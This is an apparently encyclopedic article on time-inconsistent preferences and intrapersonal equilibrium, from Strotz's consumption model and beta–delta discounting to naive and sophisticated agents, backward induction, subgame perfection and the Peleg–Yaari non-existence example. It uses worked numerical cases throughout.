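# Nash equilibrium between successive selves: consistent planning and its open-loop and closed-loop forms

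## Why a plan made today may be rejected tomorrow

In economics and decision theory, a person's preferences are time-inconsistent when the plan they prefer today is not the one they will prefer later, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. For example, someone decides in January to start saving in March. When March comes, their income and prices are what they expected, but they would now rather start in May. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and mathematicians who work on control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time, took it up in the 2000s.

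One way to find a plan that a person will carry out is to treat the person at each date as a separate decision maker, or self, with that date's preferences. An intrapersonal equilibrium is a plan from which no self gains by departing, given what the other selves do.

### Strotz's model of a fixed stock

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the problem the form in which economists still study it. A person owns a fixed stock of some good, K(0), and consumes it between date 0 and date T. The stock earns no interest and the future holds no uncertainty, so the only decision is how fast to consume. Write C(t) for the rate of consumption at date t, and u(C(t), t) for the satisfaction that it yields at that date. Judged from date τ, a whole path of consumption is worth

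Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt, taken from 0 to T.

The function λ is the discount function. It gives the weight of satisfaction at a certain distance from the present, and λ(0) = 1.

Calendar date and distance in time enter this formula in different places, and the result depends on that distinction. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If he gives it a high weight because that day is his birthday, the weight belongs in u and stays the same as the day approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it belongs in λ and changes each day.

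At date 0 the best plan spreads the stock so that an extra unit of the good adds the same discounted satisfaction whenever the person consumes it. If a unit added more in one month than in another, shifting some consumption between the two months would raise the total. With m(t) for the marginal utility of consumption at date t (the satisfaction from one more unit), the condition is

λ(t) · m(t) = a constant, for every t from 0 to T.

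Now let the person reconsider at some later date τ, with whatever stock remains. The same reasoning applies, but the distances have shrunk:

λ(t − τ) · m(t) = another constant, for every t from τ to T.

The old plan survives only if it meets both conditions. Dividing one by the other shows that the ratio λ(t)/λ(t − τ) must then be the same for every t from τ onwards. At t = τ the ratio equals λ(τ), because λ(0) = 1, so it must equal λ(τ) throughout:

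λ(t) = λ(τ) · λ(t − τ).

The weight on a long delay must therefore be the product of the weights on the shorter delays that make it up. Among smooth discount functions, only the exponential form, λ(t) = k to the power t for some constant k, has this property at every τ. Strotz reaches the same conclusion by comparing rates of change. He finds that λ must fall by the same proportion per unit of time at every delay, and calls this the "harmony case". An exponential λ is also sufficient for consistency, because moving the date of judgment from 0 to τ multiplies the value of every path by the same number and so does not change which path is best.

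Suppose a person has a stock of 7 units to consume over three periods. Utility is logarithmic, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. With k = 1/2 the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the plan is to consume 4, then 2, then 1. After the first period, 3 units remain. The weights on the two remaining periods are now 1 and 1/2, so the best plan is still to consume 2 and then 1, and the person has no reason to change it.

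The theorem assumes that the weight depends only on distance. If it may also depend on the calendar date, other forms of discounting also keep plans consistent. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the general condition that the weight the self at date t puts on a later date s must equal σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ of the date. A person with such weights can discount one decade steeply and the next hardly at all and still never revise a plan, because all selves agree on the relative importance of any two dates that still lie ahead. Exponential discounting is the only form that meets Tyson's condition and depends only on distance.

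### Beta–delta discounting

Most applied work uses a very simple departure from the exponential form, which Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced. Time runs in periods. The self in period t values the stream of utilities u(t), u(t+1), u(t+2) and so on at

u(t) + β · [δ · u(t+1) + δ² · u(t+2) + δ³ · u(t+3) + …],

where δ is an ordinary discount factor, at most 1, and β lies between 0 and 1. Present utility has weight 1, and utility k periods ahead has weight β times δ to the power k. With β = 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting. With β below 1 everything in the future takes one extra cut, the same for next week as for next year. The usual name for this tendency is present bias. It took hold in economics only after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation, according to O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*.

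The inconsistency arises because the relative weight of two future periods changes when the earlier one becomes the present. Seen from today, period 6 counts δ times as much as period 5. Once period 5 arrives, period 6 counts only βδ times as much. In the consumption example, now with β = 1/2, δ = 1 and a stock of 8 units, the first self weights the three periods 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and so plans to consume 4, then 2, then 2. In the second period 4 units remain, but the second self weights the last two periods 1 and 1/2, and so prefers to consume about 2.67 and leave 1.33.

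*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an everyday example. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. Beta–delta discounting reproduces this switch. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the discounted burdens in February are 3.5 for the earlier date and 4 for the later one, so the person prefers the earlier date. On April 1 they are 7 and 4, so the person prefers to wait. With δ = 1, any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal.

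### Other sources of inconsistency

How much of the inconsistency in real choices comes from present bias is an open question. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested it on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In one set of choices a student compared $100 at once with amounts between $99 and $110 a week later. In another set the same payments lay four and five weeks ahead. Four weeks on, the student chose again between those two dates, the nearer of which had now arrived. (A second set of lists used $10, and a later version of the experiment waited five weeks.)

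The design separates three easily confused properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if, at a given date, delaying both payments equally does not change their ranking. They are time-invariant if the person ranks payments by their distance from the present, regardless of the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments does not change as the dates approach. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third.

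More than half of the students were time-consistent, and only three-quarters of that group had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain their reversals. Their preferences must have changed with the calendar date. Halevy suggests that the students may not have fully foreseen how much cash they would need. To the extent that this is right, their reversals fall outside Strotz's problem, in which nothing unexpected happens. The experiment is small, with 117 students in the main analysis and 59 in the later version, but it suggests that people can break plans for reasons other than present bias.

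Inconsistency can also arise without discounting. An investor with mean-variance preferences wants final wealth to have a high expected value and a low variance, and the variance includes the square of expected final wealth. Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, attribute the inconsistency to this non-linearity, which means that the value of a plan today is not the average of the values that later selves will put on it.

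Suppose an investor maximises the mean of wealth minus one-tenth of its variance. A coin toss will leave wealth at 30 or 10, and after a bad toss the investor may take a second bet that adds 8 or subtracts 4 with equal probability. Before the toss, planning to take that bet raises the mean from 20 to 21. It also lowers the variance from 100 to 99, because it narrows the gap between average wealth after a good toss and after a bad one. The plan therefore scores 11.1, compared with 10 without the bet. After a bad toss, there is no longer a gap to narrow, and the bet only adds variance. Taking it now scores 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 and refusing it scores 10, so the investor refuses.

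*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of the field, adds probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are. An outcome that was unlikely at the start may be quite likely halfway through, and people then stop overweighting it. Groups may also reject their earlier plans. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a group with no dictator cannot have stationary preferences but may still be time-consistent, provided that its preferences can depend on the calendar date. They were replying to recent work which had suggested that such a group will almost always have time-inconsistent preferences.

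### Committed, naive and sophisticated agents

If a person's preferences will shift, their behavior also depends on whether they foresee the shift and whether they can do anything about it.

A committed agent solves the problem once, at the start, and binds later selves to carry out the solution whether they like it or not. Strotz found many attempts at commitment in everyday life. People joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes whose low returns made them hard to justify on other grounds. He himself took his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) models a milder device, an asset that consumers must begin to sell one period before they receive the money. Strotz was puzzled that commitment is not even more common. He attributed this to uncertainty, because people who do not know their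 future tastes and opportunities also value keeping their options open.

A naive agent makes a new plan at each date, expecting to follow it, but carries out only the first step. In the example with 8 units, the agent consumes 4, then 2.67, then 1.33, a path that no self would have chosen from the start.

A sophisticated agent foresees the changes and cannot prevent them. Strotz advises such a person to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", a rule that he calls consistent planning. Future disobedience then limits the choice of plan in much the same way as the budget does. (The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" are apparently due to the economist Robert Pollak, writing in 1968.)

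Real people seem to be partly sophisticated and partly naive about their future self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only someone who expects self-control problems would pay for an alcohol clinic or a Christmas club, while people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Most economic models nevertheless assume sophistication, and Tyson doubts that the evidence for it is as strong as it looks. Retirement plans that restrict withdrawals may be the work of paternalistic employers and governments, and need not show that savers wanted to limit their own future choices.

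### A choice of one film in four weeks

In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The pleasure is immediate, there is no cost, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Each Saturday the person can only go or wait, and waiting does not commit them to a later date. If they still have the coupon on the fourth Saturday, they use it then.

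Each self counts a film today at its full worth and any later film at half.

| Self in | Film in period 1 | Film in period 2 | Film in period 3 | Film in period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Period 2 | past | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Period 3 | past | past | 8 | 6.5 |
| Period 4 | past | past | past | 13 |

If the first self could commit, it would choose period 4, since 6.5 is the largest number in its row. A person with no present bias would choose the same film, so the bias has done no harm so far.

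The naive agent begins with the same intention and waits. In period 2 the good film is worth 5 and the last one 6.5, so the agent waits again. In period 3 the film showing is worth 8 and the last one still 6.5, so the agent goes to the cinema a week early. The first self would have valued that outcome at 4. The third self would have waited for the final film only if β were above 8/13, or about 0.62.

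### The vocabulary of games

A sophisticated agent needs more than the table, because what the first self should do depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the third will do. Game theory studies such interdependent decisions.

The players in a game are its separate decision makers, which here are the selves. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation where that player might have to act, including ones that may never arise. In the film example, a full set of strategies includes an action for each of the four Saturdays, even if the person uses the coupon on the first.

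A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone while the others keep theirs. This requirement applies only to the course of play that the strategies produce, so an equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out if the occasion arose. Subgame perfection, a term the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, rules out such threats by imposing the same requirement after every possible history, including those the strategies never reach.

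In the terms of control theory, the state is what later selves inherit, and the control is what a self chooses. In Strotz's problem, the state is the remaining stock and the control is the rate of consumption. In the film example, the state is whether the coupon is still unused and the control is whether to go or wait. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) applies these terms to a game between selves, in which "Player t" sets the control only at date t and influences later selves only through the state. The extent of this influence depends on whether later selves follow a closed-loop policy, which responds to the state, or an open-loop policy, which does not.

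## Present and future selves as players in a game

Economists write a sophisticated agent's problem as a game by specifying the players, what each can choose, how each judges the result, and what each takes as given.

### Players, actions and preferences

In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2020) build the game for a child whose preferences change as he grows up, but the construction fits anyone with a finite number of decisions ahead. The game has one player for each period, self 1 to self n. Self i chooses from the actions available to it, which earlier choices may limit, as when earlier selves have consumed part of a stock. Each self has its own utility function, which ranks whole paths of actions from the first period to the last. A self cannot change past actions, but they may still affect its utility, because people enjoy good memories.

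When a self chooses, it knows what earlier selves did and takes those actions as given. It also takes later selves' strategies as given, but not their actions, because those may depend on its choice. If a commitment device exists, such as a film coupon valid only in the fourth week, buying it is one of self 1's possible actions.

Sophistication is a demanding assumption. Self 1 must know the preferences of every later self, must know that self 2 will know the preferences of self 3 and its successors, and so on to the last self.

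He and Zhou state the equilibrium condition for discrete time. Let û be a plan that gives an action û(t, x) for each date t and each state x. Let J(t, x; a, û) be the value, by the preferences of the self at date t, of taking action a now in state x if all later selves follow û. The plan is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, for every t and every x,

J(t, x; û(t, x), û) ≥ J(t, x; a, û) for every available action a.

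Each self therefore varies only its own action, whereas a committed agent would choose the whole remaining plan.

### Solving the film example backwards

The self in the last period has no later self to predict, so one can start there and work back to the present. Game theorists call this backward induction. The table applies it to the film example, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 and β = 1/2.

| Self in | Value of going now | What happens if it waits | Value of waiting | Choice |
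|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 4 | 13 | no further film | none | go |
| Period 3 | 8 | self 4 goes | 6.5 | go |
| Period 2 | 5 | self 3 goes | 4 | go |
| Period 1 | 3 | self 2 goes | 2.5 | go |

The sophisticated agent goes in period 1 and sees the worst film, while the naive agent, with identical preferences, waits until period 3. Self 1 would prefer the naive agent's outcome, which it values at 4, but cannot achieve it because self 2 would use the coupon before then.

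O'Donoghue and Rabin call this process unwinding and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Both players betray each other in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and by the same reasoning they don't cooperate in any earlier round. Similarly, self 2 has no reason to wait because it expects self 3 to give in, and self 1, expecting self 2 to give in, has no reason to wait either.

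The result is sensitive to β. At 0.61, selves 2 and 3 would still go, but self 1 now waits, so the agent sees the second film. At 0.62, self 3 is just willing to wait for the last film, which is the best of the four. The earlier selves expect this and wait too, so the agent sees it.

A weak present bias can do great harm if the game is long. Suppose β is 0.9 and each week's film is 10 percent better than the last, for 52 weeks. To each self, next week's film is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as this week's, so every self that expects its successor to go will go itself, and the sophisticated agent sees the first film. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for the last film and goes in week 51, when the film is worth about 117 times as much as the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when rewards are immediate, only sophisticated people suffer severe losses from a small bias.

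With immediate costs it is naive people who are at risk. In a companion example by the same economists, which the online essay *Getting Rational Now or Later* quotes, someone must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The benefit of a finished report comes later and is the same whichever day the person chooses, so only the cost of the missed film matters. With β at 1/2, the naive agent puts the work off three times and misses the best film. For the sophisticated agent, backward induction gives a different pattern:

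- Self 4 must write the report, at a cost of 13.
- Self 3 compares a cost of 8 now with half of 13 later, and waits.
- Self 2 knows that self 3 would wait. It compares 5 now with 6.5, and writes the report.
- Self 1 knows that self 2 will write it. It compares 3 now with 2.5, and waits.

In the notation of Duke University's lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), the sophisticated agent's strategy for the report is (no, yes, no, yes). Self 2 does the work because self 3 would choose "no" if the report were still unfinished, so self 3 never has to make that choice.

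### Choosing an amount

In these examples each self can only act or wait. A self that chooses how much to do can also influence later selves through the amount of work it leaves them. Heifetz and colleagues give the child three days to finish a chore of size 3. Doing an amount x in one day takes x² hours, so spreading the work over several days saves time. The child has beta–delta preferences with β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

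Self 2 does one-third of whatever remains on day 2 and leaves two-thirds for day 3. A naive self 1 expects an even split of the remainder and does 0.6 units of the chore. A sophisticated self 1 foresees that the uneven split will waste time, so it does a little more. In equilibrium, selves 1, 2 and 3 do about 0.65, 0.78 and 1.57 units.

This path is an equilibrium, but another path would suit every self better. In the example, selves 2 and 3 also value the leisure they remember, without discounting it. If someone could make the child do 0.68, 0.82 and 1.50, all three selves would gain, though self 2 only very slightly. The child cannot reach this path alone, because self 2 would do less than its part once self 1 had done the extra work. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, for all but exceptional combinations of preferences, some other path makes at least one self better off and none worse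 off, provided no self's equilibrium action is at the limit of what it may choose.

### Pollak's correction of Strotz

Strotz already described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the yearly proceeds of an estate. Every year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with favorites of his own. The brother in charge may set up an irrevocable trust, or he may give his favorites extra now because he knows they will later be out of favor.

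In Strotz's mathematics, one self could not change what the next inherits. He gave the self at each date control over a short interval, then let the interval shrink to zero. He held total consumption within the interval fixed, so the self could choose its timing but could not save more for its successors. Only the slope of the discount function at zero delay affects that choice. Strotz concluded that a sophisticated person behaves like an exponential discounter whose constant rate equals the rate at which the true discount function begins to fall.

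In a footnote he considered the version that economists now use, in which time is discrete and each self chooses its own period's consumption. He thought it "more complex and less fruitful in its implications" and left it for later work.

Robert Pollak took up the problem of consistent planning in 1968. Encarnacion describes Pollak's procedure in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak fixed a list of dates at which the person may revise the plan. For the last date, he found the path the person would then like best, as a function of the remaining stock. Working back to the start, he found the best path at each earlier date among those that continue as the later selves would choose. He then let the number of revision dates grow without limit and assumed that the paths converge.

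Logarithmic utility provides a test of the two methods. Take again the stock of 8 units, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Self 2 consumes two-thirds of whatever it receives, and self 3 consumes the rest. If self 1 leaves R units, it values the later consumption at

½ · ln(2R/3) + ½ · ln(R/3) = ln R + ½ · ln(2/3) + ½ · ln(1/3).

The last two terms do not depend on R, so self 1 maximises ln(8 − R) + ln R and leaves 4 units. A naive self 1 expects self 2 to split the remainder equally, which changes those two terms but not ln R, so it also leaves 4. Both agents consume 4, then 2.67, then 1.33, but only the sophisticated agent expected this path.

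Pollak showed that under logarithmic utility the naive and sophisticated paths always coincide, whatever the form of the discount function, and that they still do as the revision dates become more frequent. Strotz's formula for the sophisticated path gives a path different from the naive one, so the formula had to be wrong.

The error can be large. Suppose that the weight on satisfaction s years ahead is 1/(1 + s) and that the stock must last nine years. This weight initially falls at a rate of 100 percent a year, so Strotz's formula gives the consumption of an exponential discounter with that rate, which leaves only 37 percent of the stock after one year. Under Pollak's method, the person initially consumes at a yearly rate of 43 percent of the stock, and 64 percent remains after one year. Strotz's formula does not account for the weight falling more slowly at longer delays, which gives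 even an impatient self a reason to save.

According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Encarnacion did not, objecting that Pollak's plan is consistent only because it restricts what later selves may do, which amounts to commitment. This misreads the procedure, which restricts what the present self can expect while each later self still picks what it likes best.

Encarnacion's own proposal keeps Strotz's idea of replacing the person's true discount function with an exponential one, but sets the rate so that the present has the right weight relative to the whole future. In the nine-year example that rate is about 42 percent, and the first step is the same as Pollak's. Five years later, the plan has the person consume at a yearly rate of 52 percent of the remaining stock, while a self who still had the original preferences would choose 62 percent. The person will follow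 the plan only if their preferences have really changed. Strotz thought this sometimes happens, because parents and society train children to discount at a constant rate.

### How far the coincidence extends

When self 1 foresees that self 2 will consume too much, it has reasons both to save less and to save more. Self 2 will use part of any savings in a way that self 1 does not favor, which makes saving less attractive. But self 3 will also be poorer than self 1 would like, so an extra unit that reaches self 3 does more good. Under logarithmic utility, these effects cancel exactly.

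*Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends the comparison to utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ means that utility flattens more quickly as consumption rises, and θ = 1 means logarithmic utility. In the example with 8 units, when θ = 2, the sophisticated agent saves slightly more in the first period, consuming 3.28 while the naive agent consumes 3.31. When θ = 1/2, the sophisticated agent saves less, consuming 5.52 while the naive agent consumes 5.33.

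The coincidence can also occur without logarithmic utility. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) trace one class of cases to preferences under which self 1's best consumption does not depend on the prices of later consumption. In one of their examples, which does not use logarithmic utility, self 1 always spends exactly half its wealth, so foreseeing what self 2 will do with the rest does not change its choice.

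Selden and Wei also show that in such cases a person whose tastes never change could have chosen the same path. Someone with logarithmic utility would choose the amounts 4, 2.67 and 1.33 if they always gave the three dates weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. An observer who sees only the consumption could not tell that person apart from the naive agent or the sophisticated one.

Economists have confused naive agents with sophisticated ones. Robert Barro's 1999 growth model combines logarithmic utility with a discount rate that falls at longer delays. In *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner point out that Barro solved the model for a naive agent, but many later authors took the agent to be sophisticated. They suggest that the solution looked like a consistent plan because the agent consumes a constant share of wealth.

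### Nash equilibrium or subgame perfection

Pollak's correction left open what should count as an equilibrium between selves, and Tyson describes the debate that followed as long and productive. Phelps and Pollak had already noted in 1968 that when each generation chooses only its own saving, the sophisticated path is a Nash equilibrium between generations. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari applied the idea to changing tastes in general. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) describes Peleg and Yaari as treating each decision period as a distinct player and solving for the Nash equilibria.

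According to Giocoli's *Nash Equilibrium* (2017), John Nash published the concept in a one-page paper in 1950, when he was a 21-year-old doctoral student.

In a game between selves, each player moves only once. From a given start, the selves' strategies produce one path, along which self i faces only one history, so changing what self i would do after any other history does not affect the outcome. Nash's condition therefore requires self i's action to be best after that one history, given the strategies of later selves, whereas Pollak's procedure requires it to be best after every history that earlier selves could have produced. Heifetz and colleagues define the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium this way, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between selves.

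A game with two selves shows the difference. Self 1 can end the game, which gives each self 2, or continue. If self 1 continues, self 2 chooses between an outcome worth 3 to self 1 and 1 to self 2, and an outcome worth 0 to each.

| | Self 2 would choose (3, 1) | Self 2 would choose (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1 ends the game | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Self 1 continues | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose self 1 ends the game and self 2's strategy is to choose (0, 0). Self 1 cannot gain by continuing, since it would get 0 instead of 2. Self 2 cannot gain by changing its strategy, since its turn never comes. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because if self 2 had to choose, it would take 1 over 0. Self 1 can foresee that, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium it continues and gets 3.

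The same thing can happen with the Saturday report. Suppose self 1 writes it at once, and the strategy of selves 2 and 3 is to put it off. Self 1 then compares a cost of 3 now with half of 13, and is right to start work. No later self has to act, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it produces the result that a person without present bias would choose. But it depends on self 1's mistaken fear that the later selves would put the report off, when self 2 would in fact write it if it were still unwritten.

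When successive selves consume a stock, Nash equilibrium from a fixed starting stock rules out very little. In the example with 8 units, suppose that self 2 will consume two-thirds of what it inherits if it inherits exactly 6 units, and will otherwise consume everything. If self 1 leaves any other amount, self 3 gets nothing, which is infinitely bad for self 1 under logarithmic utility. Self 1 therefore leaves exactly 6 units, the selves consume 2, 4 and 2, and none of them can gain by deviating. Replacing 6 by any other amount between 0 and 8 gives another equilibrium. Subgame perfection rules out self 2's plan to consume everything, because leaving self 3 with nothing would be just as bad for self 2. Self 2 instead consumes two-thirds of whatever remains, which is best from every starting stock, and the only possible path is 4, 2.67 and 1.33.

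The stricter condition is the natural one for a sophisticated agent, who has no reason to expect an action that no later self would want to take. Strotz's rule also limits the person to plans they will actually follow, so a plan cannot include a threat that self 2 would never carry out. The case for the weaker condition is practical, because when choices are continuous, a plan that meets the stricter one may not exist, as Peleg and Yaari noted.

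Even subgame perfection can allow more than one outcome when a self is indifferent. In the film example, if β is exactly 8/13, self 3 values the third and last films equally. If self 3 would go to the third film, self 2 goes to the second. If self 3 would wait, selves 1 and 2 wait too, and the agent sees the last film. Both outcomes are subgame perfect, but self 1 values the last film at 8 and the second at about 3.1.

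Strotz's rule would select the plan that ends with the last film. In Gul and Pesendorfer's version of the model, the agent likewise picks the consistent plan that is best by the earliest preferences. Asheim (1997) argues more generally that consistent planning needs a stricter requirement than subgame perfection, and relates the problem to that of groups whose members can renegotiate an agreement.

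## When an equilibrium exists over a finite number of periods

Backward induction always finds an equilibrium if the game has finitely many periods and each self chooses from a finite list of actions, because every self then compares finitely many outcomes, at least one of which is best. If every self always has a single best action, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a self has more than one best action, as in the film example with β = 8/13, each way of breaking the tie leads to an equilibrium.

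Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler (1992), in *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play*, give an example with a single solution. A young self can spend its money on holidays, worth 10 to it, or save. If it saves, the old self can spend the money on travel, worth 20 to the young self and 10 to the old one, or on a home for the aged, worth 5 to the young self and 100 to the old one. The old self would choose the home, so the young self spends the money on holidays. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler report that people often told them the young self should save because 100 is so large. They reply that if the young self cared about the old one, its own payoffs would already include that concern.

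Their paper also covers games between several people whose preferences change. If the number of choices is finite and nobody forgets what they knew or did, such games have an equilibrium between the selves, though the selves may need to randomise. Ferreira and colleagues consider Nash equilibrium between selves too weak because it rules out only deviations by a single self, and several selves of the same person could easily deviate together. They define a "credible equilibrium", which also rules out joint deviations that the selves involved would actually carry out, and prove that one always exists.

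### Ties when a self chooses an amount

Finding an equilibrium is harder when a self can choose any amount within a range. Suppose self 1 does an amount x of preparatory work on a project, where x can be any number from 0 to 1. Self 2 then completes the project (a = 1) or drops it (a = 0). Self 1 gets 2a − x, and self 2 gets a(x − 1/2).

Self 2 completes the project if x is above 1/2, drops it if x is below 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. Suppose self 2 drops the project at 1/2. Self 1 must then do more than 1/2 to get the project completed. It gets 1.49 from x = 0.51 and 1.499 from x = 0.501, and for any x above 1/2, a slightly smaller one is better. Self 1 therefore has no best choice, so there is no equilibrium in which self 2 drops the project at 1/2. Randomizing at 1/2 would not help, because any chance of self 2 dropping the project makes 1/2 worse for self 1 than an amount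 just above it.

If self 2 would complete the project at x = 1/2, self 1 chooses exactly 1/2 and gets 1.5. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it exists only because self 2, who is indifferent at that point, does what self 1 wants.

With two selves, settling ties in favor of self 1 works quite generally. If utilities are continuous, an action that is best for amounts arbitrarily close to some x is also best, or tied for best, at x itself. The set of all pairs (x, a) in which a is a best response to x is therefore closed, meaning that it contains its boundary points. In the example, it includes both (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1). Self 1 can then choose a favorite pair from this set, which exists because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

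### The Peleg–Yaari example

With three selves, the first may need the third to break a tie one way while the second wants it broken the other way. Peleg and Yaari found an example, and Gul and Pesendorfer give a version using beta–delta preferences, with four periods, β = 1/2, δ = 1, and utility equal to consumption.

- Self 1 picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
- Self 2 can consume 0.4, in which case selves 3 and 4 consume 1 each. Or it can consume 1 and leave a choice to self 3.
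- Self 3, if it has a choice, can take γ now and leave nothing for self 4, or take nothing and leave 1 for self 4.

Self 3 counts self 4's consumption at half, so it takes γ if γ is above 0.5 and waits if γ is below 0.5. Self 2 gets 1.4 from consuming 0.4. If it consumes 1, it gets 1.5 when self 3 waits and 1 + γ/2 when self 3 takes γ, which is at most 1.4. (At γ = 0.8 self 2 is also indifferent, and the tie goes to self 1, which prefers that self 2 consume 0.4.)

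| Self 1's choice of γ | What self 3 would do | What self 2 does | Value to self 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to just below 0.5 | wait | consumes 1 | 2 − γ |
| Exactly 0.5, if self 3 would wait | wait | consumes 1 | 1.5 |
| Exactly 0.5, if self 3 would take γ | take γ | consumes 0.4 | 1.7 |
| From just above 0.5 to 0.8 | take γ | consumes 0.4 | 2.2 − γ |

In Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of a consistent plan, each self chooses its favorite among the plans that all later selves would carry out. Self 2 therefore settles self 3's tie in favor of waiting. Choosing γ = 0.4 then gives self 1 at most 1.6, but choosing a number just above 0.5 would give it almost 1.7. Self 1 again has no best choice, so no consistent plan exists.

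Self 1 would like self 3 to take γ at the tie because the prospect of this deters self 2 from consuming 1. If self 2 had already consumed 1, self 1 too would prefer self 3 to wait. The threat to take γ is credible because self 3 loses nothing by carrying it out.

The game does have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which self 3 takes γ whenever γ is at least 0.5, self 2 consumes 0.4 in the same cases, and self 1 chooses exactly 0.5. The non-existence result therefore applies to consistent plans in which the self who moves just before a tie chooses how to break it, not to subgame perfection in general.

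Gul and Pesendorfer state that any rule for ties that depends only on past consumption leads to similar contradictions. A second decision problem shows why. Self 1 now chooses its own consumption γ, between 0.4 and 0.6, and self 2 must consume 1. Self 3 faces the same options as before. Self 1 gets 1 + γ if self 3 waits and 0.5 + 1.5γ if self 3 takes γ. Self 1 wants γ to be as high as possible without tempting self 3, so it has a best choice only if self 3 waits at γ = 0.5.

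When γ = 0.5, self 3 faces the same consumption history (0.5, then 1) and the same remaining options in both problems. The first problem has an equilibrium only if self 3 takes γ at that point with probability at least 0.4, while the second has one only if self 3 waits with certainty. A rule based only on past consumption and remaining options therefore cannot produce an equilibrium in both problems.

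Peleg and Yaari solved this by letting a self's behavior also depend on the decision problems that earlier selves faced. Self 3 can then take γ in one problem and wait in the other, even though the two problems don't differ in anything it cares about.

### How general the problem is

Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 5 turns the example into a general result. It concerns a person who, before consumption begins, ranks decision problems by the best consistent plan that each allows. Consumption in each period can be any number from 0 to 1, and the theorem makes four assumptions:

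- The person can face any decision problem in which the options form closed and bounded sets.
- Every self's utility is continuous and rises with consumption in every period.
- Each self agrees with the initial ranking whenever it compares two paths that are the same up to and including its own period. Selves therefore disagree only about how much the present should count against the future.
- Preference reversals occur even when little is at stake. Close to any consumption path there are two others, identical up to some period, that the self in that period and the next self rank in opposite orders. (The theorem requires this for every period except the last two.)

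Under these assumptions, a consistent plan exists for every decision problem only if there are at most three periods. Beta–delta preferences satisfy the conditions on preferences whenever β is below 1 and the utility of consumption is continuous and strictly increasing. With three periods, the last self consumes as much as it can, so only the first two selves have a real choice. Breaking the second self's ties in favor of the first then gives a consistent plan.

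The proof constructs a problem like Peleg and Yaari's for any preferences of this kind. It adjusts two options until a later self is indifferent between them. An earlier self can then make the later self prefer one of them by giving up a small amount of consumption, ε. Any positive ε works, so the earlier self always wants a smaller one, but an ε of zero does not work.

The theorem depends heavily on its first assumption. It shows that some decision problem has no consistent plan, and the proof can use a very artificial problem. A person who only has to divide a stock over several periods may never face that problem.

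### Ways to restore existence

Subgame-perfect equilibria exist in many more cases than consistent plans do, because later selves can break the same tie differently after different histories. Suppose that utilities are continuous and that each self chooses from a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with earlier choices. We can find the equilibria by working backwards and keeping, at each stage, all the outcomes that later selves could produce in equilibrium, rather than selecting one. Each action then has a worst outcome for the self that is choosing. An outcome can be part of an equilibrium if that self likes it at least as much as the worst outcome of every other action, because later selves can respond to a deviation with the worst outcome that could follow it.

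At least one outcome always passes this test. Some sequence of actions has worst outcomes that reach or approach the best worst-case value for the self. Because the sets are closed, a subsequence of these actions and outcomes converges to an action followed by an equilibrium outcome, and this limit gives the self that value. The outcomes that pass also form a closed set, so the same argument applies to the previous self.

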